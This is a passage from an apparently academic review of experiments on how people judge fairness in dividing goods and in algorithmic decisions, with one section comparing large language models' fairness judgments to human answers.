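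When items can't be divided, the stricter standards may be impossible to meet. If two people both want a single item, for example, one of them has to go without (Hosseini, 2024, *The Fairness Fair*). Theorists have therefore weakened the standards. Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) requires that any envy disappear once we ignore some item in the envied bundle. Proportionality up to one good (PROP1) requires that each person would reach their proportional share with one more item. Allocations that meet these weaker standards always exist when the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, and a computer can find them quickly.

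The weaker standards are so permissive that, from Ana's point of view, both are met even if she receives only the clock. Once the painting is removed from the bundle of painting and ring, what remains is worth only 4 to her, and adding the piano to her own bundle would raise her total to 19. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who receive such a bundle consider it fair.

### Pirates and treasure

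Experiments on dividing goods go back at least to Yaari and Bar-Hillel in 1984. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) tested the newer definitions on 150 Mechanical Turk workers, who each played one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. The program assigned every pirate a random value between 1 and 50 for each item. Each participant judged ten allocations, which the researchers chose so that the participant's own bundle met one standard but failed a stricter one.

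The participants formed five groups of 30. One group saw only their own bundle and said whether it was acceptable. The other four groups saw everyone's bundles. Two of these said whether their own bundle was acceptable, and the other two said whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate. In each pair, one group also learned how the other pirates valued the bundles.

People who saw only their own bundle accepted bundles just below the maximin share significantly less often than any other kind. The researchers found no significant differences among bundles at or above the maximin share, even between one at the maximin share and one worth half of the treasure. Participants accepted PROP1 bundles 78% of the time and proportional ones 85% of the time, but with a sample this small, the difference could be due to chance.

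Once people saw everyone's bundles, the ranking of the standards depended on the question.

| Question | Values participants knew | Envy-free allocations significantly fairer than |
|---|---|---|
| Is your share acceptable? | Their own | EF1 |
| Is your share acceptable? | Everyone's | PROP1 |
| Keep or swap? | Their own | Proportional, maximin share, PROP1, EF1 |
| Keep or swap? | Everyone's | Proportional, maximin share, PROP1, EF1 |

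Hosseini and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether people generally prefer envy-based or share-based standards. Envy-freeness has a clear advantage only with the swap question, which nearly restates the definition because a bundle is envy-free if no swap would improve it. A pirate who cares only about treasure will keep every envy-free bundle and trade away the others. Participants behaved much like this, taking swaps that benefited them at another pirate's expense 85% of the time when they knew only their own values and 72% when they also knew the other pirates' values.

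A scenario in *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows how asking people whether their share is acceptable differs from asking whether they would swap it. You value a pirate treasure at $241, your own bundle at $58, just under a quarter of the total, and the other three pirates' bundles at $17, $73 and $93. You might well call your $58 bundle acceptable and still take the $93 one if someone offered it. Han and colleagues report that participants judged 73% of shares acceptable but kept only 31% when they could swap.

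The researchers left the word "fair" out of both questions because participants might understand it in different ways. Several participants raised fairness anyway, writing that although their own share was acceptable, "it doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew!"

People do seem to apply another standard when someone asks them for the fairest allocation. The economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe put ten such cases to people in a questionnaire published in 2007, and Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, report the answers. In one case, three people share three items and five units of money:

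| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the items go to the first, second and third person in order, their owners value them at 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person leaves everyone with 45, but the third person envies the first because she values the first person's item at 50. Giving the money to the third person instead removes all envy and leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50. Of the respondents, 55.1% chose the equal outcome and 12.7% chose the envy-free one.

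Choosing equality wasted nothing here, since both outcomes use up all the items and the money. But in another case, where the equal allocation met none of the other standards, 32.6% still chose it, more than chose any other allocation. Respondents answered much the same way when they were one of the recipients. Having a stake is therefore probably not enough to explain the pirates' self-interest, and the invitation to swap may explain more of it.

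The three standards from fair division were designed to avoid comparing one person's value with another's. Envy-freeness for Ana depends only on how she values each bundle. Most respondents in the case with money did compare values between people, treating 45 for one person as equal to 45 for another.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Some researchers use large language models to simulate human participants. Hosseini and Khanna gave the 2007 cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each model for the fairest allocation 100 times per case. In the case with five units of money, GPT-4o proposed the equal outcome 8% of the time and Gemini 2%, while the other two never did. Across the ten cases, the models tended to propose efficient or envy-free allocations and allowed much larger inequalities than people did.

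Two of the models answered differently when they could choose from a menu of people's most common answers. GPT-4o then picked the equal allocation more than 60% of the time in each of five cases, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Llama and Gemini rarely picked it. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models often worked greedily, giving each item to someone who valued it highly, and made reasoning errors. Without the menu, GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have failed to find the equal allocation rather than rejected it.

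*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) reports a far larger test of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on randomly generated cases. When told to be fair, the models reached 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value. They did badly on EF1, with the most envious person's bundle worth on average only 17% to 36% of what EF1 requires. A standard algorithm that maximizes the product of everyone's values met EF1 every time and still reached 86% of the highest total. The test had no human comparison group, so it shows how the models depart from a mathematical definition but not how they differ from people.

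All of these models date from 2024. Han and colleagues' audit includes newer ones and compares them directly with people. They gave the pirate scenarios to Phi-4-14B, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-70B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra. They paired each of the 150 human participants with a simulated participant who answered the same ten questions in the same order.

The models' answers matched those of their human partners 55% (DeepSeek-R1) to 67% (Phi-4) of the time. A perfect match was impossible because people who saw the same scenario often disagreed. But larger models and models with stronger reasoning did no better, and agreement was highest for very small and very large bundles, where people agree with one another anyway.

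Most of the models were stricter than people. The table covers bundles that were proportional, met the maximin share or met PROP1.

| Share of bundles judged acceptable | Saw own bundle only | Saw everyone's bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 33% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 43% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34% | 19% |
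| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |

Several models accepted about a third of the bundles when they saw only their own. A rule of accepting only bundles worth at least a quarter of the treasure would produce this rate, since only one of the three kinds of bundle is worth that much. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4), and it fits this explanation, because these models mostly checked whether they had received a quarter. The three models at the bottom of the table became stricter still when they could see everyone's bundles, often because another pirate had something they preferred.

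Han and colleagues also describe the models as more self-interested than people. Phi-4 and the two Gemini models took swaps that hurt another pirate significantly more often than people did, and most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense. When people knew everyone's values, they made such swaps in 17% of the cases where they could have, but that is only seven out of 41, and some may have been mistakes. People also took fewer than half of the swaps that would have benefited both sides, while every model took more than 80%. Generosity doesn't explain turning down a trade that helps both sides, so part of the difference may be that the models are better at arithmetic.

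Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 and Gemma-3 further on the human answers, but this did not solve the problem. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptable shares, but only by giving the most common human answer whether or not the allocation was fair. Gemma-3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. The researchers blame the small amount of human data, which came from the same 150 people.

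## How much do the answers depend on understanding and presentation?

The pirate experiment showed that people's answers can depend on the question. Answers about group definitions are even more prone to this problem, because people have to understand a rule about rates before they can judge it. An answer shows a preference for a definition only if the person understood the definition and would have answered the same way with a different chart or wording. Misunderstanding is common, and charts can change people's choices considerably. In one large experiment, the wording of the question mattered less than the researchers expected.

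### Nine questions about a hiring rule

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, gave 147 people a plain-language version of demographic parity. Some read about a hiring manager who had to make sure that women's share of the job offers equaled their share of the applicants. Others read about a manager giving employee awards or a teacher giving lollipops for art projects, but the scenario did not significantly affect how well participants understood the rule.

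Participants then answered nine questions about the rule. In one, they had to work out how many of 200 women must receive offers if 10 of 100 men do (20). In another, they had to say whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because one group may have fewer qualified people than the other.

The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Someone guessing at random would average 4, because seven of the questions had two possible answers and the other two had four.

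| Participants in the first study | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Said they applied only the given rule | 7.09 |
| Said they used their own ideas | 4.90 |
| Said they used a mixture | 4.68 |
| Explained the rule correctly in their own words | 7.71 |
| Explained it incorrectly | 4.24 |
| Objected to the rule | 7.02 |
| Approved of the rule | 5.50 |

Participants were told to use only the given rule, but 57 of the 146 who answered a question about this said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas. They may have understood the rule and refused to apply it, but Saha and colleagues think it more likely that they didn't understand it, because they were also worse at explaining the rule and less likely to object to it. Either way, if a survey had asked for their opinion of demographic parity, many of them would have been judging something else.

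### The same test with four rules

In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 349 people to one of four hiring rules. The average score across all four rules was 53%. The table shows how much lower people scored with each of the other three rules than those assigned demographic parity, after adjusting for education.

| Rule | What must be the same for men and women | Score compared with demographic parity |
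|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of candidates who receive offers | – |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of unqualified candidates who receive offers | −5 points |
| Equalized odds | Error rates for qualified and for unqualified candidates | −8 points |
| Equal opportunity, stated through false negatives | Share of qualified candidates who do *not* receive offers | −11 points |

Only the 11-point difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of models they tried. Several participants wrote that they did not understand why qualified candidates would go without offers.

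The difficulty may come more from the negative wording than from equal opportunity itself. Saha and colleagues tested only the negative version. Sasaki and colleagues described equal opportunity positively, as an equal chance for qualified candidates, and their participants often chose it.

The test was also less reliable in this study. People's answers to the nine questions were not very consistent with each other, so the researchers dropped the worst questions separately for each rule, leaving seven about demographic parity and four about the false negative rule. If the answer formats were the same as in the first study, someone guessing would average 43% on the seven questions and 38% on the four, so the choice of questions could explain part of the 11-point difference.

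Half of the participants in the second study said they had not relied only on the given rule. Education made a larger difference to scores than the choice of rule did. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school.

### How confusion can make a definition popular

In the first study, people who objected to demographic parity understood it better than people who approved of it. An invented example shows how this could distort a survey. Suppose that 40% of the people who understand a rule approve of it, while 80% of those who misunderstand it approve because it sounds fair. Researchers ask 100 people about each of two rules:

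| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who understand the rule | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, approve | 32 | 16 |
| People who misunderstand it | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, approve | 16 | 48 |
| Total approval | 48% | 64% |

The two rules are equally popular among people who understand them, but the hard rule appears to win by 16 points.

The real effect is probably much smaller. In the second study, people who liked or agreed with their rule had slightly lower scores, but the correlation was only −0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. Neither study shows that better understanding causes people to object. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a definition may notice the trade-offs in any such rule. They also worry that unfair systems may remain in use because the people who understand them least are the least likely to protest.

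A confusing definition may gain support when a survey asks people to approve or reject it on its own, but lose support to simpler rules when people choose between several. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the rule of equal numbers may have done well in France partly because it is the easiest to understand.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they have understood is easier than testing them, but it is unreliable. In Saha and colleagues' first study, people who felt more confident tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.39), but in the second, confidence and scores were unrelated.

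Tools such as *EARN Fairness* explain fairness definitions to the public, but according to Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, nobody had tested whether the users of these tools understood them. They examined this with FairAware, a dashboard that displays the fairness of an algorithm for suggesting job vacancies, and recruited 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers. The data were synthetic, with some common biases built in.

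The FairAware dashboard shows four measures for each group, including demographic parity, and combines them into an overall score. Users can change how much each measure counts. Participants took a test on this material, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes, and took the test again. Six of the nine questions asked for written answers, which made guessing harder than in Saha and colleagues' quiz. The median score was 39.6% before using the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards.

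Participants also rated how well they understood the tool. These ratings correlated at only 0.26 with their test scores, but at 0.51 with their self-reported prior familiarity with fairness metrics. That familiarity had no clear relationship with the scores. One confident participant, asked to explain an answer, wrote "because it is very clear." The HR employees did no better than the job seekers.

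Specialists can also make mistakes with fairness measures. Verheyden and colleagues define the impact ratio as a group's rate of vacancy suggestions divided by the rate of the most privileged group. They note that values below 0.8 often count as discrimination, so a high ratio is good. In their discussion, however, they describe a high ratio as a sign of unfairness.

Despite the low test scores, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a trait of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "women," and 14 were wrong. Participants who spent more time on the task were more likely to succeed, and the successful participants were somewhat younger, but test scores did not predict success. The dashboard displays each group's score, so a patient user can find the lowest one without knowing what the score measures. The researchers didn't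 assign how long people worked, and careful people may simply take more time, so the result doesn't show that slowing people down would help.

This matters for surveys because choosing a definition is more like the test than the search for the lowest score. A person can identify the group that fares worst without knowing what she would give up by choosing equal opportunity over demographic parity.

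### Text, charts and true outcomes

Differences in display may partly explain why the bail survey and the experiment with ten people conflict. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned participants to different displays. They recruited 80 people and analyzed the answers of 75. Participants decided whether an algorithm should use each of several pieces of information, such as a person's age or the size of a loan, to predict loan repayment or reoffending. The study did not ask them about fairness definitions.

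Half of the participants saw the data as scatterplots and half as short written summaries. The effect of the display depended on the kind of information. Suppose someone who has seen a scatterplot has a 50% chance of letting a loan algorithm use the applicant's age. According to the researchers' statistical model, that chance would fall to about 31% if the person read a summary instead. For the size of the loan, a 50% chance would rise to about 68%.

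The researchers also varied whether participants could see the true outcomes. When the algorithm predicted reoffending, participants who could see who had actually reoffended were less willing to let it use the information. For loans, seeing who had repaid made little difference. Each combination of display and outcomes had only about 20 participants, so these estimates are rough.

Some of the effect may come from people who couldn't read the graphs. Participants who saw scatterplots with true outcomes often complained, and one called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher." People who scored higher on a short graph-reading test rated the use of the information as less fair on average. The difference was barely significant, but it resembles Saha and colleagues' finding that people who understood a rule better were more critical of it.

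Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, tested how the display of returns affects a choice that directly involves demographic parity. In 48 rounds, 1,326 participants chose between two investment models. For example, one model might return 50% to both men and women, and the other 40% to men and 80% to women, for a higher average of 60%. Participants chose the equal model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% of the time when they saw bar charts.

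Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to calculate the difference between men and women, while bar charts draw attention to the tallest bar. In a follow-up with 410 people, rephrasing the text or changing the colors or direction of the bars made little difference. However, participants were asked which model they would invest with, so they could think the equal model fairer and still choose the more profitable one.

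A difference of 15 percentage points could change which option wins in many of the surveys described so far. It also makes the idea that bar charts reduced support for equal outcomes in the bail survey more plausible. That is still a guess, because nobody has compared bar charts with the rows of ten people that Srivastava and colleagues used.

### The criterion determines the size of the gap

The procedure for choosing a definition can also affect the result. In the job-coaching experiment by Kandul and colleagues, guiding questions moved people toward equal opportunity, though random answers could have done the same. The researchers emphasize a change in the share of people who chose a different criterion, which compares how many people in each whole group got coaching and found a job. Of 54 people who chose a definition directly, 4 chose this one, and 10 of 55 reached it through the questions.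 The researchers report this difference as highly significant, with a z-score of 3.28, but these counts give a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

After choosing a criterion, participants calculated it for white and Black job seekers and rated the fairness of the agency's decisions from 1 to 7. All participants judged the same decisions.

| Criterion | White job seekers | Black job seekers | Average fairness rating |
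|---|---|---|---|
| Error parity | 77% | 72% | 4.20 |
| Equal opportunity | 78% | 69% | 3.44 |
| Demographic parity | 88% | 67% | 2.95 |
| Equal share of the whole group who get coaching and find a job | 69% | 46% | 2.50 |

The larger the gap people calculated, the less fair they considered the decisions. Kandul and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap affects these ratings and the criterion does not. But the data can't separate the two effects, because everyone who chose the same criterion saw the same gap. People who already thought the decisions were fair may also have been more likely to choose error parity.

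The guidance did not significantly change the average rating, which isn't surprising because it mostly moved people from error parity to equal opportunity, and both criteria show small gaps. If ratings depended on the criterion alone, this shift would have lowered the average by only about 0.2 points. Guidance toward demographic parity could have lowered it more. Kandul and colleagues call perceptions of fairness "malleable" and warn that someone could use such guidance to manipulate people.

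### "Most fair" or "should get"

In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) tested the effect of question wording in a conjoint experiment with 747 Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant chose ten times between two invented people whose age, criminal history, health, race and other traits varied at random. Depending on the group, the choice was about housing, college tuition, a life-saving COVID treatment or relief from mild COVID discomfort.

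Some participants chose the "most fair" outcome, while others simply said whom they would choose. The researchers also varied whether participants gave the service to one person or took it away from one. They tested each change of wording for each of the four services, which makes eight tests:

| Service | "Most fair" against no mention of fairness | Giving against taking away |
|---|---|---|
| Life-saving treatment | No significant effect | No significant effect |
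| Housing | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Relief from discomfort | No significant effect | p = 0.03 |
| Tuition | p = 0.03 | p < 0.001 |

With eight tests, a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence, so only the effect of giving or taking away tuition is convincing. Hannan and colleagues suggest that people may be more sensitive to wording when less is at stake. They acknowledge that their manipulation of the word "fair" may have been too weak.

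The type of service affected participants' answers more than the wording did. Participants favored older people for housing and pain relief but younger people for tuition and life-saving treatment. Democrats also gave almost 10% more to other Democrats, and Republicans gave about 5% more to other Republicans.

Participants also rated how much each trait had influenced them. Their ratings roughly matched their choices for most traits, but they overestimated the influence of health, especially for the life-saving treatment. Bansak and Paulson found a similar mismatch for equal false positive rates. Asking people which principle they hold may therefore give a different answer from inferring it from their choices.

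These results don't settle whether the word "discriminatory" influenced Srivastava and colleagues' participants, because Hannan and colleagues asked who should receive a service, not which algorithm treats two groups fairly.

### What a survey has to control

Researchers should test comprehension before they ask for opinions, with questions that a guesser would probably fail. Education has a large effect on the scores, so excluding everyone who does badly would disproportionately remove people with less education. Saha and colleagues expect biased algorithms to do the most harm to marginalized people and those with the least education. It's better to report results both for everybody and for only those who passed.

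The display should include the information people need to apply each definition. For example, they can't apply equal opportunity without knowing who was qualified. Researchers should also randomly assign people to different displays, such as text, bar charts and pictures of individual people. If support for a definition stays about the same across these displays, the display probably isn't causing that support.

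The survey should present each definition, especially equal opportunity, in both positive and negative wording. It should also avoid labels that reveal the expected answer. In another of Gaba and colleagues' experiments, participants were less likely to choose a model labeled as biased, even when it was the fairer one.

Researchers also need to choose the answer options carefully. Lima and colleagues found broad support for "fair" algorithms, but they defined fairness only as an equal chance for similar people and acknowledge that other definitions might have received different support. A survey that compares definitions should include the main competing ones and let people reject them all. When people reach a definition through a series of questions, researchers should also calculate how often random answers would lead to each definition.

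The last factor to control for is the respondent's own stake. Gaba and colleagues asked some participants to invest for themselves and others to invest for a client whose gender they did not know. The table shows how often participants chose the model with equal returns.

| Who gains from the unequal model | Investing for themselves | Investing for a client |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own gender | 21.7% | 38.3% |
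| The other gender | 59.0% | 50.1% |

Participants who invested for themselves were 37 percentage points more likely to choose equality when inequality would have hurt their own gender. The difference was 12 points when they invested for a client. Asking about strangers therefore reduces the influence of self-interest but may not remove it. Researchers can measure what remains by varying which group is at a disadvantage, as Harrison and colleagues did in the bail survey, and comparing the answers of people inside and outside that group.

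## What do people ask for beyond the standard definitions?

Most surveys of group fairness offer a short list of definitions that researchers wrote in advance. When researchers ask more openly, people often discuss which facts about a person the decision maker uses and whether those facts should count. Suppose two employers reject the same applicants, one because of their test results and the other because they have relatives with criminal records. Both employers have the same confusion matrix for every group, so every group definition gives the same result for both, though many people would judge them differently.

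### Which facts are fair to use?

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans about the questionnaire behind COMPAS, the risk score in ProPublica's investigation. Participants read that judges use a computer program to help decide who gets bail, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information. Each kind came with an example question, such as how many of the defendant's friends have ever been arrested.

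| Information about the defendant | Fair to use (5–7) | Unfair to use (1–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes toward crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighborhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
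| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behavior at school | 21% | 71% |

These answers come from the 196 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk. The other 380, who were more representative of the US population, ranked the inputs similarly but agreed with one another less. Most of the Turk workers thought five of the ten inputs were unfair, although none of the inputs was race or gender.

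To explain the ratings, the researchers also asked participants whether each input had each of eight properties, again on a scale from 1 to 7. For a person with a 50% chance of calling an input fair, the table shows how that chance differs when one property rating is one point higher.

| Property of the input | Chance of calling it fair after a one-point rise |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 71% |
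| It can cause the person to break the terms of bail | 56% |
| Someone can assess it reliably | 56% |
| The person can change it by choice | 54% |
| It is private | 49% |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 46% |
| Using it can harm groups that the law protects | 49% (not significant) |
| Membership in a protected group can cause it | 51% (not significant) |

Neither of the two properties about discrimination made a clear difference. Participants may still have cared about discrimination, since the list left out race and gender, the inputs most likely to raise that worry. The large effect of relevance is not very surprising, because saying that a fact is irrelevant to a decision is close to saying that nobody should use it.

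People disagreed a lot about the inputs in the middle of the list. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that a single statistical model could use a Turk worker's ratings of an input on eight properties to predict, with 88% accuracy, whether that worker called it fair. They infer that people share roughly the same moral reasoning and mostly disagree about facts, such as whether a dangerous neighborhood makes someone more likely to break bail. If so, better data might settle some of the disagreement.

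For comparison with the 88%, simply guessing the majority's answer for each input would be right about 72% of the time. People may also reason in the other direction, first deciding that an input is unfair and then calling it irrelevant. The researchers compared the property ratings with those of people who never saw the fairness question and found little difference. The question itself therefore probably didn't change the ratings, but people can form an opinion about fairness without being asked.

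### Political views and experience of bail hearings

In a follow-up, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues asked 329 Americans about eight inputs, this time including age, gender and race. Participants thought it largely fair to use the current charge and the adult criminal record, less fair to use the juvenile record, and unfair to use age, gender or race.

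Conservatives were more accepting than liberals of almost every input. The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative," or about one point in total. For juvenile offenses, the total difference was about 1.5 points. Yet all the political groups ranked the eight inputs in nearly the same order. If a court wanted to drop the least acceptable inputs, liberals and conservatives would therefore give similar advice about which to drop first, but would disagree about how many to drop.

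Participants who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanors 0.7 points lower. This is suggestive because they may have seen the effects of using such information. But there were only about 48 of them, and the researchers tested ten personal characteristics against eight inputs, so a few of the 80 results would look significant by chance. People who attend bail hearings may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

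According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, Albach and Wright extended the 2018 survey to six settings, including loans and hospital resources, and found mostly consistent judgments. It is much less clear how well such findings hold outside the United States. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that 23 had collected their data in the United States and almost all the rest in other Western democracies.

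### Parents and social workers on a child welfare tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child abuse hotline see a risk score from a predictive tool when they decide which reports to investigate. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 people about a simplified version of the tool with synthetic data. Eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and the other four were parents. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system.

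The participants explored the predictions through an interface with three views and thought aloud as they worked:

- A case view shows two children's records side by side. Participants said whether the algorithm should treat the two alike or give one priority.
- A similarity view arranges all the other cases by their distance from a chosen child. Participants set the weight of each feature in that distance, so each of them could build a personal similarity metric.
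- A group view shows error rates and other measures for any groups the participant wants to compare.

The researchers also asked whether a fair algorithm should follow each of three rules, and repeated the questions for five traits. One rule, *unawareness*, means leaving the trait out of the model.

| People in favor, out of 12 | Child's age | Child's gender | Family's race | Average over five traits |
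|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 8 | 8 | 8 | 66.7% |
| Demographic parity | 3 | 7 | 6 | 43.3% |
| Unawareness | 2 | 6 | 6 | 41.7% |

Cheng and colleagues accurately describe this as a slight preference for equalized odds. Every participant gave the same answer about equalized odds for all five traits, so the 66.7% represents eight people, compared with about five who favored each of the other rules. Participants could also endorse several rules at once, and some who liked equal accuracy did not want to achieve it by lowering accuracy for one group.

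The interviews showed that participants were answering different questions, which a questionnaire would have hidden. Some considered whether equal rates would be *enough* to make the algorithm fair, some whether they were *necessary*, and others whether anyone should *force* the algorithm to produce them. One man rejected demographic parity even though he thought a fair algorithm would ideally flag different groups at similar rates. The counts in the table therefore combine answers to all three questions.

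Few participants wanted demographic parity across ages, because they expected small children to be at greater risk. One student proposed a rule that was not on the list, that the share of each group the algorithm flags should match the share that is really at risk. If (TP + FP)/N equals the base rate, (TP + FN)/N, then FP = FN, so each group must have as many false alarms as missed cases. The employer whose true positive rate and predictive value were both 0.8 meets this condition, with 12 errors of each kind in group A and 6 in group B. The rule is hard to apply because the real rate of abuse is hard to know. Another student pointed out that children under five are not yet at school, so there are fewer adults who see them and might report a problem.

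Participants also judged 14 fixed pairs of cases without seeing the algorithm's predictions. Most wanted equal treatment when the cases differed only in the family's race or in the gender of the child or the alleged abuser. But all 12 participants agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people prioritized the younger child and five wanted equal treatment. Such disagreement is a problem for individual fairness, which requires a single answer for each pair.

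Some complaints involved no comparison. One student called it unfair that the algorithm rated a child as low risk when the only parent faced an allegation of substance abuse, because she thought the rating was wrong.

### Choosing measures for a credit model

In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), people without AI training made fairness decisions that specialists normally make. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants examined a model that rates bank customers as good or bad credit risks. They chose which traits to protect, picked a fairness measure for each from a list of eight or described their own, and set the largest deviation they would accept. The researchers analyzed the answers of 26 people, who together made 128 pairings of a trait with a measure.

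| Measure | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing only this trait doesn't change a person's rating | 31 |
| Custom measure | Usually two of the listed measures at once | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal rates of good ratings among people who are alike in another respect, such as savings | 18 |
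| Consistency | Similar people get the same rating | 18 |
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | 10 |
| Equal false positive rates or predictive parity | As defined earlier | 3 |
| Demographic parity | Equal rates of good ratings | 0 |

Most participants combined measures that compare groups with measures that compare individuals, and 20 of the 26 used different measures for different traits. Several combined equal opportunity with counterfactual fairness, so that qualified people in each group would have the same chance and no one's rating would depend on the trait itself. Participants also wanted to protect more traits than the law does. Gender and foreign worker status were the most common choices, with 21 people each, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone.

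Nobody chose demographic parity, although it was the clear favorite in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment. The interface described the strengths and limitations of each measure, which may have contributed to this result.

The most popular measure is in effect a rule about a model's inputs. In the version participants saw, a model that ignores gender always passes the test for gender, no matter how differently it treats men and women overall.

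On average, participants accepted a deviation of only 6% from counterfactual fairness for age and 3.2% from equalized odds for foreign workers, while specialists often allow 10% or 20%. But participants did not have to give anything up to set these strict limits, and most people in Mourali and colleagues' follow-up would not give up accuracy to close a small gap.

### Criteria that people wrote themselves

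The researchers recruited 30 people for the credit study but left out four of them, and some answers from three others, because these people judged the model by the information it should or shouldn't use. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, ran a similar study with a tool that could handle rules about inputs, and 12 of the 18 participants wrote at least one. The tool's separate screen for these rules may have encouraged them, but the earlier tool had no place for such rules at all. A survey that offers only outcome measures will make demands about inputs look rarer than they are.

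Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. They then learned about eight standard measures and, with a researcher's help, turned their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. They produced 47. Of these, 15 applied a standard measure, 8 combined several, 6 were new measures of outcomes, and 18 were rules about inputs. Here are four of them, lightly reworded:

| Criterion in words | Formula |
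|---|---|
| Among people with bad credit who want a short loan, foreign workers and others are equally likely to get a good rating | P(rated good, given bad credit, short loan, foreign worker) = P(rated good, given bad credit, short loan, not a foreign worker) |
| Few people with good credit get a bad rating | FN/(TP + FN) is low |
| The model does not use gender, foreign worker status or telephone | None of the three is in the set of inputs |
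| Credit history and savings count, gender and age do not, and credit history counts most | w(history) ≠ 0, w(savings) ≠ 0, w(gender) = w(age) = 0, and w(history) > w(any other input) |

The criterion about short loans is a narrower version of equal false positive rates. The one about people with good credit doesn't compare groups, much like the bail participant's complaint that 35% was a high error rate for anyone. Checking either criterion requires only the model's ratings, the true outcomes and a few facts about the applicants.

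The other two are also formulas, but they describe the model rather than its results. Here w is the weight that the model gives an input. A weight depends on the input's unit of measurement, so weights can be compared only when the inputs are on a common scale. For example, recording loans in thousands makes the weight of the loan amount a thousand times larger without changing any prediction. Removing an input such as race may not remove its influence, because a zip code can strongly predict race, as Cheng and colleagues note.

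Participants seem to have understood the material with about an hour and a half of individual help. They averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question multiple-choice test. FairAware's 18 users, most of whom had university degrees, scored much lower after a shorter session, but they took a different test.

All 47 criteria could become formulas because the researchers asked for criteria that a computer could check. In the child welfare interviews, people also wanted some things that a formula can't express. One student, when asked whether unequal error rates were unfair, answered that "it depends on why the difference is there." Another wanted to know where the algorithm was less accurate so that staff could find out why, but she did not want anyone to equalize the error rates. A formula can detect the gap that should prompt such an inquiry, but it can't establish the cause or ensure that anyone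 investigates.

### An algorithm, a lottery, a rule or a person

People may also care what kind of procedure makes the decision. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents about a school district that couldn't afford a tutor for every student who needed one. The district was considering an algorithm that predicts which students will have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared the algorithm with one of four methods already in use, all of which gave some weight to family finances and school performance.

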